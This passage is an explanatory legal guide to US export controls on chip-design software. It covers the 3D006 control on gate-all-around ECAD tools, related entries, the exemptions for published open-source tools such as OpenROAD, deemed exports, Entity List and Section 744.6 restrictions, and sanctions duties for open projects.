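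A tool that falls between these two is harder to classify. Suppose the company had planned from the start to build one optimiser for both FinFETs and nanosheets, and could document this. Release (b)(4) would seem to apply, since the developers knew that customers would also use the program for ordinary chips. But the sheet-width algorithm would still be just as useful for gate-all-around design. A cautious exporter would ask BIS for a classification.

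### The comments of September 2022

BIS anticipated some of these problems in the rule. It wrote that ECAD programs differ in their capabilities rather than in the type of chip they are used to design. Some programs might still be "particularly suited" to designing complex GAAFET circuits, but the relevant details could be proprietary, which would make the "specially designed" requirements "difficult to ascertain in specific ECAD software".

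BIS therefore asked industry which features it should look for. It was interested in any feature that helped designers of gate-all-around circuits with synthesis, placement and routing, timing and clock trees, power and heat, or signal integrity. Its examples included a highly efficient automatic router and a display that let designers quickly change a simulated circuit and see the effect. Many ordinary EDA programs fit those descriptions, so the examples don't help much in determining the limits of 3D991.

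The companies mostly replied with questions. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control*, Synopsys wanted BIS to confirm publicly that releases (b)(3) and (b)(4) could take EDA software out of 3D006. These are the most important releases for a vendor that developed its gate-all-around tools from its FinFET tools.

Synopsys also filed a joint comment with its competitors Cadence and Siemens, asking how the definition applies to software used to design chips both with and without GAAFETs, and to software that isn't used for both. They called this a "binary and threshold question" and said an answer would help exporters classify their products and decide when to ask for an official ruling. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, asked BIS to confirm that certain ECAD software would fall outside both the heading and the two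 paragraphs.

An industry group formed after the Wassenaar decision, the Ad Hoc Working Group on Item 3D6, also asked BIS to confirm that the releases could apply. The group estimated that the three leading vendors have between 5,000 and 10,000 customers worldwide and said that these customers could need a licence in future. The estimate is an upper limit and probably far above the number of companies affected, because it includes customers that never design a gate-all-around chip and customers in countries to which exports need no licence. The group added that licences would be necessary only "when and if" someone identified specially designed software.

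The working group, Synopsys and STMicroelectronics urged BIS to allow exception TSR. Synopsys pointed out that users of this software have operations around the world, and argued that TSR would protect national security well enough. The working group also wanted officials to consider software piracy when reviewing applications. It said that pirated copies keep all their essential capabilities, but their users may ignore US licence rules.

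BIS has not adopted any of these requests in the entry. The eCFR text, which includes BIS's 2024 additions to the list, still excludes TSR and has no note about the releases. Apart from a few words introducing the technical notes, the wording is the same as in 2022, so exporters have to apply the general definition themselves or ask BIS about a particular product.

### Related controls since 2022

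The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has left 3D006 almost unchanged but has added several related entries. The most important is 3E905, which controls technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around structures. BIS added it in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, an interim final rule of 6 September 2024.

BIS says that 3E905 doesn't cover chip design, though its name suggests that it could. A note in the entry limits it to process technology for making GAAFET structures at a wafer factory. This includes process recipes, which are the settings for a particular manufacturing step, such as temperature or gas flow. The note excludes GDSII layout files, EDA tools and any other technology for producing the layout files. It also excludes the vertical gate-all-around structures in 3D NAND, a common type of memory. 3D006 has no such exclusion, though few tools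 for 3D NAND would probably meet its other conditions.

PDKs contain a foundry's information about its own process, so 3E905 could have covered them. The 2024 rule exempts them unless they include libraries implementing functions or technologies for chips listed in 3A001, a stricter entry for electronics. A PDK therefore doesn't fall under 3E905 merely because it is for gate-all-around transistors.

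3E905 is much stricter than 3D006 about destinations:

| | 3D006 | 3E905 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Design software | Manufacturing process technology |
| Origin | Wassenaar decision | Coordination among partner countries, outside Wassenaar |
| Licence needed for | Countries with an X in the chart | All countries |
| Applications for China | No special policy in the 2022 rule | Presumption of denial |
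| Main exception | Strategic Trade Authorization | Implemented Export Controls |

The last exception in the table, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), dates from 2024. It lets companies send certain items without a licence to countries whose governments have adopted equivalent controls on those items. BIS publishes a list of the countries and items that qualify. 3D006 isn't among the eligible entries, which are for controls that partner countries coordinated outside the existing international groups.

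The 2024 rule also has special provisions for foreign employees, because BIS judged that US companies working with gate-all-around technology struggle to hire and keep foreign experts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini set these out in a flowchart, *Deemed Export License Requirements and Reporting* (2024). The strictest provisions apply to people from countries in BIS's groups D:1 (national security concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes), both of which include China. If they already worked for the company on 6 September 2024, a general licence lets them see 3E905 technology, and the company must report to BIS every year. The company needs an individual licence for those it hired later. Employees from most other countries require neither a licence nor reporting.

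For gate-all-around work, that general licence covers only technology under 3E905. A Chinese engineer who joined a US company in 2023 could keep working on process recipes under it, but her employer would still need a licence to show her the source code of a closed design tool controlled under 3D006.

BIS's list of entries that the 2024 rule added or revised includes 3E905 but not 3D006. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, lists the two next to each other in its staff guide to the rule, which could give the impression that the rule changed both.

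The same rule created 3D907, for software that reconstructs a chip's layout from electron microscope images. The software aligns images of the chip's layers and converts them into GDSII data or a netlist, roughly reversing the usual design flow. BIS wants to make chips harder to copy, and requires a licence to export 3D907 software to any country.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued another interim final rule, which added controls on semiconductor equipment and related items and clarified how the Bureau controls the keys that unlock software tools. This rule introduced the entries for multi-die and multipatterning software, which have simpler wording than 3D006. The multi-die entry, 3D992.b, covers ECAD software "designed for" integrating several dies, if it offers floor planning and can design or simulate the dies together with their package. The multipatterning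 entry, 3D993.b, uses the words "designed or modified". Neither entry uses "specially designed", so an exporter can't rely on the releases in Section 772.1 to exclude software from them.

These entries could matter for tools that 3D006 does not cover. FinFET chips often need multipatterning, and anyone exporting a program designed for it has to consider 3D993, even if the program is unrelated to gate-all-around transistors. BIS also ruled out Strategic Trade Authorization for both entries.

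In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS mentions neither 3D006 nor 3E905.

### Equivalent controls in other countries

Japan, the United Kingdom and nearly all EU countries belong to Wassenaar, so they agreed to the same control on gate-all-around design software in December 2021. The EU's dual-use list includes it under the same number, 3D006. However, each government issues its own licences and interprets the wording itself.

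Countries' controls differ mainly in how they interpret "specially designed". Export Compliance Daily reported that STMicroelectronics, in its comments to BIS, said the EU has no standard definition of the term and leaves interpretation to each member state's authorities. The numbered releases are part of US regulations, and a company can't assume that French or Japanese officials will apply them. The same optimiser for FinFETs and nanosheets might therefore escape the control in one country and need a licence in another, and a vendor with developers in both countries would have to classify it twice.

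The members have more in common on published software. Wassenaar exempts software "in the public domain" from its control lists. In export control, that phrase refers to public access. Its meaning in copyright law, works that nobody owns, would exclude nearly all open-source programs. BIS's definition of "published" closely follows Wassenaar's wording and disregards copyright. If other members read that wording the same way, open tools such as Yosys and OpenROAD would be exempt from their versions of 3D006 too, even though both projects keep their copyright.

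## What happens when an open project supports gate-all-around chips?

An open project can support gate-all-around transistors without changing its design tools. General-purpose tools get most of their information about a transistor from a process design kit (PDK) or from a model, which is a set of equations that predicts the transistor's current from its voltages. If someone publishes a PDK or model for a gate-all-around process, existing tools may be able to read it. But an algorithm that helps only with gate-all-around circuits could fall under 3D006 if it were private.

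### Public kits and models

FreePDK3 is a free kit for 3-nanometre chip design, which NC State University (2021) developed with Synopsys and offers with "no strings attached". *FreePDK3 Predictive Process Design Kit* (2021) lists the contents of the first version as design rules, a layer stack, rule files for physical checks and models for estimating the resistance and capacitance of wires. The kit is "predictive", so its rules are informed guesses about a 3-nanometre process rather than a particular factory's rules. The 3-nanometre label doesn't establish that the transistors are gate-all-around, since some 3-nanometre chips use FinFETs.

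FreePDK3's libraries and scripts work with Synopsys's commercial design platforms, so an engineer in Shanghai who downloads the kit still needs closed software subject to the EAR, unless she rewrites the scripts and rule files for open tools.

mflowgen's *FreePDK45 and the Nangate Open Cell Library* explains that NC State University's older 45-nanometre kit lets students work without confidentiality agreements or licence fees, but nobody can manufacture the resulting designs because the kit matches no real process. The university's *FreePDK* page requires visitors to accept the Apache 2.0 licence before downloading the kit. Anyone can accept it, and the licence permits redistribution, so the kit should still count as published.

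*TCAD Modelling and PDK Development For 3nm GAAFET Technology*, a Georgia Tech thesis by Kini, models a 3-nanometre gate-all-around transistor, designs standard cells for it and runs a full physical design flow to check that the cells work. The thesis is in a public repository, so its text is published. Any simulation files or cell libraries that Kini withheld would need separate analysis.

Even if this material were private, 3D006 probably wouldn't cover it, because a kit or a transistor model doesn't turn RTL into GDSII or optimise timing by itself. For private simulations of manufacturing steps, the relevant entry is 3E905, which applies only to process technology for a "wafer production facility". The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) pointed out that BIS had not defined that phrase, and asked for a definition with a minimum number of wafers. Without one, it is hard to say whether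 a university cleanroom that makes a few test wafers a year would count.

### A public tool that matches 3D006

If OpenROAD released a nanosheet timing optimiser like the commercial one described earlier, the program would fit the description in 3D006, but as published code it would be outside the EAR. When BIS explained the new control in 2022, it didn't mention open-source tools.

Once the optimiser is released, anyone in China could download it without a licence, and a Chinese engineer in California could read its source without one. Most difficulties arise before the release, or when someone combines the public code with something private.

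### Private branches before release

Developers often work on a change in a private branch, a copy of the code that only selected people can see. The branch isn't published, even if the developers plan to release it next month.

University teams can usually rely on the exclusion for fundamental research. Company developers sometimes can too, but only for work that counts as research. A new placement algorithm would qualify more easily than a redesigned menu, but the regulations don't define the line between research and routine programming.

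If no exclusion applies, the branch is subject to the EAR. An ordinary improvement would probably fall under 3D991 and seldom need a licence, but a nanosheet optimiser would probably fall under 3D006 and need a licence before a Chinese engineer could read the source code.

Sharing the branch inside the United States is an export only if a recipient is a "foreign person." UC San Diego's *Process Design Kit (PDK) Guidance* notes that permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons, so a Chinese engineer with a green card could see the code.

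Copying the branch to a server abroad is normally an export, but BIS makes an exception for files with strong end-to-end encryption if no third party can decrypt them and the owner doesn't intentionally store them in an arms-embargoed country such as China. An ordinary code-hosting service probably wouldn't meet these conditions, because it needs to read the files to display them.

### Showing unpublished code to a foreign colleague

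The developers may need a licence to send the private optimiser to a colleague in Beijing for comments. They don't need one if the rule on submissions for publication applies, for example because the colleague is a co-author.

That rule doesn't name source code but probably includes it, since the section as a whole applies to software.

It is less clear how the rules treat maintainers of open projects. Maintainers accept or reject code much as editors accept or reject papers, but BIS lists only editors of journals, magazines, newspapers and trade publications. Developers can avoid the question by submitting their change as a public pull request, a proposal that anyone can read on the project's website, because the code is then public even if the maintainers reject it.

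If no exclusion applies, whether a licence is needed depends on the destination. A 3D006 tool can go to an ordinary colleague in Munich without a licence, but if that colleague shows its source code to a Chinese employee, that is a deemed reexport to China. BIS permits some such releases to permanent employees without a licence. Under one permitted arrangement, the employer must have procedures against diversion, screen the employee for close contacts with arms-embargoed countries and obtain a confidentiality agreement.

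If the developers need a licence to send someone the code, they need the same authorisation to share a password that they know will give that person access to it.

### Confidential foundry kits

A team that wants to manufacture a gate-all-around chip will need a real foundry's kit. Samsung, for example, made an early version of its first gate-all-around kit available to customers in May 2019 (Cutress, 2019, *Samsung Announces 3nm GAA MBCFET PDK, Version 0.1*). Foundries usually require a confidentiality agreement for such kits, so the kits aren't published. A Korean kit also becomes subject to the EAR once it is in the United States.

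A process design kit's classification depends on what it contains. Michigan State University's *Process Design Kit (PDK)* reports that many kits arrive classified as EAR99, while some fall under 3E991 or 3E001. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts kits without 3A001 libraries from both 3E001 and 3E905, so a kit for gate-all-around transistors isn't automatically under the strictest entry.

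The difference affects which foreign students and postdocs need a licence. UC San Diego tells its researchers that a Chinese student needs no licence for a 3E991 kit but that an Iranian postdoc does. For a 3E001 kit, the university expects to need a licence for nationals of every country except Canada. Approval usually takes one to three months, and the student or postdoc can't use the kit until then.

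Most commercial EDA tools are 3D991 and some are 3D006, so the same guidance oversimplifies when it says that EDA software is EAR99. Its more useful point is that running a design program with a controlled kit usually releases the kit's technology to the user.

The research exclusion doesn't cover a confidential kit. The team's own code may also lose the exclusion if the foundry can block its publication. Stony Brook University's *Using Process Design Kits (PDKs) in Research* advises researchers to check the kit's licence for publication restrictions.

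Confidential data can also enter an open project by accident. A contributor might upload a test case that includes a foundry's cell timings, or an error log that contains some of its design rules. The contributor would probably break the confidentiality agreement by doing so, and it is unclear whether the data would then count as published.

### A company's closed fork

Suppose a start-up copies OpenROAD, adds a private nanosheet optimiser and sells the result as a binary. The product is subject to the EAR and probably falls under 3D006 because of the optimiser. The start-up would need a licence to sell it to a customer in Shanghai, although that customer could still download the original OpenROAD.

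If the start-up had added only a better menu and technical support, the product would more likely fall under 3D991. A multipatterning module could instead bring it under 3D993. In each case, the deemed export rule also applies to the private source code.

Many vendors sell time-limited software keys. BIS classifies a key under the same ECCN as the program it unlocks. If selling the program to a customer required no licence last year but requires one now, the start-up also needs a licence to send that customer a renewal key.

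A company that distributes a fork of a GPL program such as KLayout must make the source available to customers who receive the binary. The fork is still unpublished if only a few selected customers can get it. But the GPL allows any of those customers to post the source publicly, and the posted code would then meet the definition of "published".

### Unpublished help with public code

Foreign users of open tools may also want help from the tools' developers. Explaining the public code or manual to a user in China doesn't release anything controlled, because the information is already published.

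Unpublished technical advice can be subject to the EAR even if the program it concerns is not. The ECCN depends on the subject of the advice:

| Unpublished help | Entry to check first |
|---|---|
| Designing an ordinary commercial chip | 3E991, or EAR99 if no entry applies |
| Designing a chip listed in 3A001 | 3E001 |
| Setting up a gate-all-around manufacturing step | 3E905 |
| Writing a private nanosheet optimiser for the client | 3D006, for the code itself |

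Advice on how to write such an optimiser doesn't fall under 3E001 merely because the finished program would fall under 3D006. The heading of 3E001, as the Bureau of Industry and Security revised it in 2024, covers technology for listed hardware and materials but not for listed software. A consultant would still have to check the other entries before treating the advice as EAR99, and even EAR99 advice can need a licence if the client is on the Entity List.

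Developers can avoid much of this by answering technical questions in a public forum. They still need the right to disclose the information, so this doesn't work for a foundry's secrets.

### Does uploading controlled code need permission?

A vendor doesn't appear to need BIS's permission to open-source its private 3D006 tool, because Part 734 of the EAR contains no approval step for publishing ordinary software.

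The rules on encryption support this reading. For controlled encryption software, BIS defines "export" to include putting the code on a website that people abroad can reach, unless the owner takes precautions against unauthorised transfers. BIS has no such provision for design software, so it seems to have treated encryption as a special case.

The definition of "published" includes posting on public websites, and BIS's example of the scientist and the foreign journal covers technology that the transaction itself makes public. This suggests that uploading code to a public repository is not an export of controlled software, even if the server is abroad and the code is still private when the upload begins. Sending the code first to a contractor in Beijing and asking him to upload it could cause more trouble, because the code is still private when he receives it. The vendor can avoid this by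 uploading the code directly.

Publishing code doesn't legalize earlier unlicensed exports of it. If a vendor sent private code to Beijing without a required licence in March and published it in April, the March transfer would still be a violation.

Publishing the code may require permission from an employer that owns it or from a research sponsor, including the government, that has the right to refuse.

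### What if someone publishes code without the right to do so?

BIS hasn't said whether leaked code counts as "published". If an employee posts a vendor's secret nanosheet optimiser on a public website, anyone can download it without promising to keep it confidential. BIS doesn't count copyright as a restriction on dissemination, so the code arguably meets the definition of "published".

The first argument against this is that the vendor never released the employee from the confidentiality agreement. It would also be odd if a theft could end the controls on a vendor's source code. BIS would have good reason to resist that result, and a company that relied on a leak to export the code would be taking a serious risk.

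The rules are clearer about code stolen with a password. Under BIS's definition of "release", a person who uses access information to obtain controlled software needs the same authorisation that an exporter would need to send it to that person, even if the code is later posted publicly.

An open project that discovers such code should remove it from the current version and from the repository's history. If developers keep building on it, they may later have to separate their own work from the vendor's.

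### Published code inside foreign software

Foreign software can be subject to the EAR because it contains controlled US software. The usual limit is 25% of the product's value, or 10% for destinations such as Iran. The company making the product calculates the share as follows:

controlled US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign product × 100

Published code shouldn't count towards this share. BIS counts US content only if sending it to the product's destination, in the form the foreign company received it, would need a licence, and published code doesn't need one. BIS states this exclusion explicitly only for public encryption source code, but its general method leads to the same result for Yosys or OpenROAD.

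Suppose a Dutch company builds a timing program on OpenROAD and expects total sales of $1 million. The program also includes a private US module under 3D006, for which the company paid $200,000. For China, the controlled share is 20%, so this rule doesn't make the program subject to the EAR. If the module had cost $300,000, the share would be 30%, and the program would be subject to the EAR.

A second US module, classified under 3D991 and worth $150,000, would not count toward the share for China, because it could go there without a licence. It would count for Iran, and together with the original $200,000 module would bring the share to 35%, well over the limit. The company must keep records of its calculation. It can't use the allowance to send the US modules separately, and Dutch export law still applies to the whole program.

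According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed this allowance in November 2026 for advanced computing items, including associated software, sent to certain data centres. That change doesn't concern 3D006. The rules on foreign products made with US technology or tools apply separately.

### A procedure for a university team

Suppose a team at a US university wants to add nanosheet timing optimisation to OpenROAD. The team includes a professor, a Chinese doctoral student on a visa and a German collaborator in Munich. They could proceed as follows:

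1. Check whether anyone can stop them from publishing. They should read the grant, any company contracts and the university's rules on software, looking for any right to keep the code secret.

2. Classify the code as if it were going to stay private. An algorithm that chooses nanosheet widths to speed up a circuit probably falls under 3D006. This tells the team what would happen if the research exclusion failed.

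3. Decide who can see the draft. If the team intends to publish and is free to do so, the student and the collaborator can both work on it without a licence. If a sponsor can keep it secret, the student probably needs a licence but the collaborator doesn't. The team should settle this before giving anyone access to the repository.

4. Test the code with a public kit first. An academic kit with nanosheet transistors would show whether the algorithm works, though not how well it performs in a real factory.

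5. Treat a foundry's kit as a separate item. The university should ask the foundry for the ECCN and review the confidentiality agreement before anyone receives the files. If the kit is 3E001, the student will probably need a licence, and the collaborator will need one too unless an exception applies. If the agreement also lets the foundry block publication of the algorithm, the team has to go back to step 1.

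6. Keep the kit out of the code. The team should store it in a separate place with its own access list, then search the code, test cases and logs for foundry data before releasing anything.

7. Publish the complete source in a public repository, under a licence that permits redistribution. A public pull request to OpenROAD would do. The team doesn't need to ask BIS first, and can then discuss the published code with anyone.

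8. Repeat the analysis for later private work. If the student starts a company with a closed version, its new code needs its own classification. If the team sends a chip layout to a foundry abroad, the layout file needs one too, and Michigan State University requires its researchers to obtain it before the transfer.

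## Which US restrictions still bind the people behind an open project?

People who work on an open project still have to follow US rules on what they do and whom they deal with, even if all their code is public. At the start of the EAR, BIS distinguishes items from activities and says that a person has no obligations under the regulations only if neither the item nor the activity is subject to them. Publishing code removes it from the scope of the EAR, but does not remove a private consulting job or a shipment of test boards. Treasury sanctions are a separate body of law with their own lists and exemptions.

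### Companies on the Entity List

A company on the Entity List may download OpenROAD because a listing restricts the supply of items subject to the EAR, and published code isn't subject to the EAR. The software Cadence supplied to a listed Chinese university was closed-source, so the restriction applied to it.

A listing doesn't ban all contact either. The position under the EAR depends on what the company receives:

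| Dealing with a listed company | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| It downloads a public release | No licence needed |
| It submits a patch | No licence needed to receive the patch |
| A maintainer reviews the patch on a public page | No licence needed |
| A maintainer emails it an unpublished fix | Usually needs a licence, in many cases even for EAR99 code |
| A US firm ships it a test board or a server | Usually needs a licence |
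| It uses a hosted tool without receiving any code | Probably not an export |

A patch from a listed company is an import, and the Bureau of Industry and Security told a commenter in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the EAR do not restrict imports from China. A Huawei engineer can therefore submit a timing fix to OpenROAD, and an American maintainer can merge it. The maintainer needs to take more care when replying, because comments on a public page are published, but explaining an unpublished algorithm on a private call would release technology to a listed company.

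The same reasoning applies to paid support, whatever the price. But support contracts tend to promise private help with the customer's own problems, and a consultant can't know in advance that all her answers will come from public material.

The exclusion for published material covers only information and software, not hardware. A project that mails test boards to its contributors has to check who receives them, even if their design files are public.

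The rules for hosted tools are less settled. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes a series of advisory opinions in which BIS found no export when foreigners used software on a US server, provided they couldn't download it and didn't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. On that view, a US company could let a Chinese customer run its private version of OpenROAD through a browser. The November 2026 rule narrows this position for data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power, but Wiley doesn't think the rule overturns it entirely. The company would still have to check what the service sends back to the customer, and whether the work falls under the rules on conduct described below.

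A contributor may also work for a subsidiary that isn't on the list. BIS's suspended rule on affiliates would extend the restrictions to any such firm that is at least half owned by listed parties. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that the rule also counts owners on BIS's list of military end users and on parts of Treasury's sanctions list. If BIS lets the suspension end on 10 January 2027, a project that sends private fixes or hardware abroad will have to find out who owns the recipients, but the EAR won't require this of a project that only publishes code.

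### Section 744.6 and "US persons"

Section 744.6 restricts what US persons may do, even with items that are not subject to the EAR. US persons are, roughly, American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The section therefore covers an American who maintains an open tool from Berlin, but not a German colleague in the same office.

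The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* contains two relevant sets of restrictions, one covering weapons and military intelligence and the other covering advanced chip production in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rules for published software differ between the two sets.

#### Weapons and military intelligence

Paragraph (b) requires a US person to get a licence to "support" nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or certain chemical plants, and the countries covered differ for each. The same requirement applies to supporting military-intelligence users and uses in China, Russia and several other countries.

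"Support" includes sending an item from one foreign country to another, even if the item is not subject to the EAR, when the sender knows one of these programmes will use it. It also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist such a programme.

This paragraph has no exemption for published software. If the American in Berlin emails a copy of Yosys to a Chinese military-intelligence unit, he appears to need a licence, even though the unit could download the same file. Teaching the unit's engineers to use the program would be a service, and he appears to need a licence for that too. BIS reviews applications to support military intelligence with a presumption of denial.

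On a strained, very literal reading, the words could also cover a maintainer who keeps a public repository running while knowing that some military laboratory probably uses it. The same reading would cover anyone who writes a textbook on circuit design. In its 2023 answers about "support", BIS doesn't discuss open-source projects, but it confirms that the restriction depends on knowledge and warns companies against keeping information from their executives to avoid licence requirements. A maintainer who answers a question from an anonymous user is in a much better position than one who can see that the question comes from a missile institute.

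#### Advanced chip production

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the chip restrictions in October 2022. The older rules generally applied only when a US person knew that the work would contribute to a weapons programme, and BIS (2022) argued that China's policy of combining civilian and military industry made this hard to know. It therefore required a licence for support to advanced chip production even when nobody could tell what the chips were for. Faster chips help to simulate nuclear explosions and missiles, and BIS gave gate-all-around transistors as one example of why advanced chips matter to weapons work.

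The restrictions in Section 744.6(c)(2) do exempt published software. On 13 August 2026, the text excluded information and software that Part 734 places outside the EAR, including published material and fundamental research. BIS amended other provisions of Part 744 in November, but neither its summary nor Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) mentions a change to Section 744.6.

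An American can send a public release of OpenROAD to an advanced chip factory in China without the licence that paragraph (c)(2) would otherwise require. The exemption for published software is less helpful to someone who installs and repairs a private version there, because the private additions aren't published and paragraph (c)(2) covers servicing as well as delivery.

Paragraph (c)(2) prohibits a narrower range of activities than paragraph (b). It applies to US persons who authorise a delivery, carry it out, or service the item afterwards. A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the paragraph also covered any contract or job that might benefit advanced chip production in China. BIS answered that its published guidance on the paragraph, which describes these activities, was exhaustive. The paragraph also does not cover clerical staff who arrange shipping or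 prepare invoices.

BIS has warned that anyone who obtained technology or source code in the United States and later releases it to Chinese nationals may need a licence for that release. For example, an engineer who leaves an American EDA company for an open project in Shanghai can work on the public code but can't bring the former employer's code.

#### Does the rule cover design work?

Most of paragraph (c)(2) is about factories, but one part can reach design software directly. It has three parts:

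- Any item that a US person knows will be used to develop or produce chips at a "facility" where advanced-node chips are made. These include logic chips with FinFET or gate-all-around transistors. The facility must belong to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.
- Items that match an entry for chip-making equipment, materials, software or technology, if they will be used at such a company's chip factory and the US person doesn't know whether it makes advanced chips.
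- Certain equipment, software and technology, whatever the use and whoever the user.

A Chinese company that designs chips but has no factory seems to fall outside the first two parts, at least for tools that its engineers use in their own offices, because production has to occur at the facility. But a closed program that a factory's engineers use on site to develop standard cells for a new process would probably be covered, because the EAR's definition of "development" includes design.

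The second part could cover ordinary EDA tools, because it applies to items that meet the description of any software entry in the electronics category, including 3D991. Suppose an American sales manager at a Chinese EDA company delivers its closed-source layout checker to a Chinese chip factory without knowing how advanced the factory is. Even if the program is entirely Chinese and outside the EAR, the manager would still seem to need a licence.

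The third part doesn't depend on a factory. Its list includes 3D992, which covers design software for integrating several dies into one package. On a plain reading, an American who delivers a closed, foreign-made program of this kind to any customer in China needs a licence, even if the customer is a design company. 3D006 isn't on that list, so a foreign-made optimiser for gate-all-around chips would be restricted only under one of the first two parts. This difference is odd, and may reflect BIS's interest in packaging more than any view about design tools. Neither restriction applies to published programs.

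US restrictions can cover a finished chip layout even if they don't cover the tools used to make it. A factory uses the layout file in production, so an American employee of a Chinese design company who sends a private layout to an advanced Chinese factory may be delivering an item for use there.

#### Who is exempt?

Many professional engineers are exempt from the chip restrictions because of their employer. After companies complained that the 2022 rule was too broad, BIS excluded individual US persons who work for companies based in the United States or in a group of allied and partner countries. The exclusion does not apply if a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country owns most of the employer.

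In an example in the eCFR text, a freelancer is exempt while working for a company in the United States or one of the partner countries, but any work the same freelancer does for a company based elsewhere is not exempt. This matters to open-source developers because many of them take contract work. An American who maintains a router as a volunteer and does private jobs for a start-up in Shenzhen would have to consider each job separately. The text doesn't mention volunteers who act for no company, but they can usually rely on the exemption for published software.

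US persons without an exemption should check public information about the factory, what the item can do, and any statement from the customer about its use. They can also ask BIS about a particular factory. For companies based in China, BIS normally presumes that it will refuse a licence. But it reviews an application case by case if an item outside these restrictions performs the same function, so an applicant with a closed tool might point to an open one.

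A commenter observed that no US ally had imposed a comparable restriction on its own citizens' support for advanced chips. A foreign company might therefore be tempted to have its American staff do restricted work and treat any violation as the employees' responsibility. BIS said, in reply to a related question, that it could add such a company to the Entity List.

### Treasury sanctions

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Some sanctions restrict dealings with a whole country, while others name particular people and companies, many of them on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. Being listed generally freezes a party's assets in the United States and bars US persons from dealing with it.

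The Entity List restricts the supply of items, so published code avoids it, but OFAC sanctions can apply to payments and services in either direction. Having code that is "published" under Section 734.7 doesn't make a project's dealings lawful under OFAC's rules. OFAC has its own exemptions and licences, which vary between sanctions programmes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that people may have to comply with more than one agency's rules for the same transaction, though some provisions prevent duplication. Section 744.6, for example, doesn't require a BIS licence for an activity that already needs one from OFAC. But according to BIS's *Control Policy End User and End Use Based*, Section 744.8 adds to the sanctions by restricting exports under the EAR when a party to the transaction is on the SDN List under certain programmes.

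US sanctions can also apply to companies abroad. If an American parent owned or controlled the Dutch company that built a timing program on OpenROAD, sanctions could bar the company from selling the program to Iran. BIS notes that OFAC may prohibit such sales even when a product's US content is below the EAR's limit.

#### A maintainer at a sanctioned chipmaker

Suppose an American non-profit runs an open project for checking chip layouts. One of its maintainers lives in Moscow and works for a Russian chipmaker. He reviews patches, can change the main repository, and belongs to a private mailing list where developers discuss security bugs before releasing the fixes.

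If a contributor's employer is only on the Entity List, the EAR don't require the project to remove them. They can download the code, submit patches and review other people's work in public. But a fix shared on a private mailing list before it is published may be subject to the EAR, and sending it to someone who receives it on behalf of a listed company could require a licence. The project could take the contributor off the mailing list and let them continue their other work.

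If a maintainer's employer is on the SDN List, the project has to consider whether it is dealing with the company through him. Listing a company doesn't automatically list its employees. But if he maintains the project as part of his job, the non-profit behind it may be receiving services from a blocked company and providing services in return, such as training, infrastructure or an official role. Paying his travel costs would add a transfer of money. His position is stronger if he contributes in his own time, from his own account, and the project has some evidence of this. A personal email address alone isn't much evidence.

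Removing him as maintainer would end the most formal part of the relationship, but the non-profit would still need to know whether it could accept his patches. Someone who only downloads a public release has a much weaker relationship with the project, though the non-profit may still need separate advice if a country-wide embargo applies.

The same reasoning applies to a Chinese contributor, and the answer depends on which list the employer is on. Huawei and SMIC are on the Entity List, which is why people often call them "sanctioned". That listing is a reason for a project to be careful with private code and hardware, but it doesn't by itself trigger the OFAC rules that apply to a company on the SDN List.

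OFAC also considers a company blocked if blocked parties own at least half of it, and the suspension of BIS's similar rule doesn't change that. The Linux Foundation's export guidance treats sanctions as a separate subject, so a project can't use it to answer these questions.

### Conditions from funders

A funder can restrict publication even when no export rule does. For example, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could fund design tools on the condition that it reviews papers and code before their release, or that it approves foreign members of the team. These conditions would bind the team that signed the contract, but not a volunteer who sends in an unrelated patch.

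Breaking such a condition can also lead to an export-control violation, because the team may lose the exclusion for fundamental research. A team that shows an unpublished nanosheet optimiser to a Chinese student without the approval its contract requires may both breach the contract and make an unlicensed deemed export.

Review periods suit papers better than software. A ninety-day review delays a paper once, but an open project may change its code every day. A team is better off asking the funder to approve development in a public repository from the beginning. If the funder insists on seeing each release first, the team has to keep the funded work private and treat it as unpublished until the funder has reviewed it. Code already released with approval stays published.

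### Legal duties and voluntary precautions

Projects and hosts can be stricter than the law, so a rejected patch or a closed account doesn't show that the EAR required it. A non-profit may refuse all patches from companies on the Entity List because it can't afford legal advice, and a code-hosting company may close an account because its bank or lawyers are nervous.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has acknowledged this kind of overcaution. When a commenter complained that the 2022 chip rule had disrupted supply chains, BIS said it regretted that companies might have stopped activities the rule didn't restrict. It expected confusion to fall as it published more guidance. Open projects have less help than those companies did, since most of BIS's answers are about factories and equipment.

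For a chip-tool project, the clearest legal duties are not to give listed companies hardware or unpublished code without a required licence, not to knowingly help the programmes named in Section 744.6, and to follow any sanctions that apply to a contributor or their employer. Asking contributors who employs them is usually a precaution, but it is sensible for people who will see private code or receive money. Rejecting public patches because the author is Chinese or Russian goes well beyond what the EAR requires.

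A project that removes a contributor should tell him which rule it is applying, or say that the decision is its own policy. A contributor who knows the problem is sanctions can respond by showing that he has changed jobs or works independently, but he can't do much if the project cites only "compliance" without explaining it.

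## Does a chip designed with open tools escape US chip controls?

A chip designed with open tools is usually still subject to US controls, because the EAR treat a design program and the chips designed with it as separate items, and the exclusion for published material doesn't cover hardware. If a team lays out the Ibex processor with OpenROAD and publishes the finished layout, the program and the layout file are both outside the EAR. If a US factory then makes the chip, the chip is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, although such a simple processor would need no licence for most destinations.

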